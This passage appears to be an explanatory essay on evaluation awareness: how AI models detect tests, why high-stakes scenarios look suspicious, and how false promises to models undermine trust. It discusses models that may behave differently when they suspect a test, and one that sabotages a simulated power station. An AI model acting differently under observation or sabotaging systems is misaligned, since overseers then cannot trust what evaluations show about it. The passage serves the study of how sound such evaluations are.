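Models can also rely on a bad index. Every model that judged real conversations rated the ones with replies written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, regardless of which company made the judging model. The identity of the model that wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings, although it has nothing to do with whether a conversation is a test.

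A tester can imitate casual phrasing, but high stakes are harder to disguise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* notes that a model could reasonably suspect a test when it finds itself in a high-stakes task that models aren't known to do. A dangerous model therefore has the most reason to doubt the scenarios that would reveal the most about it. Adding realistic detail helps only a little, because whoever wrote the scenario could have invented the detail too.

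Evaluation awareness can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation has consequences. A tester who sees a model sabotage a simulated power station can't be sure whether it would do the same to a real one or was treating the scenario as a game, as the models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises may have done.

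A model can be right that a scenario is probably a test and still be wrong to treat it as one. Suppose that of 1,000 emergencies users describe to it, 950 are tests. A model that assumes every one is a test will be right 95% of the time and will ignore 50 people in danger. If ignoring a real emergency does 100 units of harm and taking a test seriously does 1, the model should respond as if the emergency were real whenever it estimates more than about a 1% chance that it is. A model that reasoned this way would also be easier to judge, because it would behave much the same whether or not it had spotted the test.

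Promises raise the same problem. Suppose a developer tells a model that it can object to a task and that a person will read the objection. The model usually can't check this, and a tester could write the same sentence when nobody will read the objection. If four out of five such promises come from tests and are false, a model that knew this should give each one a 20% chance of being true, however warmly the developer words it.

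Evidence from outside the conversation might help, such as a published record of objections and what the developer did about them. But a model would know of it only through its training data or a search, and a tester could fake the search results. A more reliable remedy is for developers to make fewer false promises in tests. If only one promise in five were false, a model that knew this should give such a promise an 80% chance of being true. Testers would lose some useful scenarios, and the model would still need a way to learn that the practice had changed.
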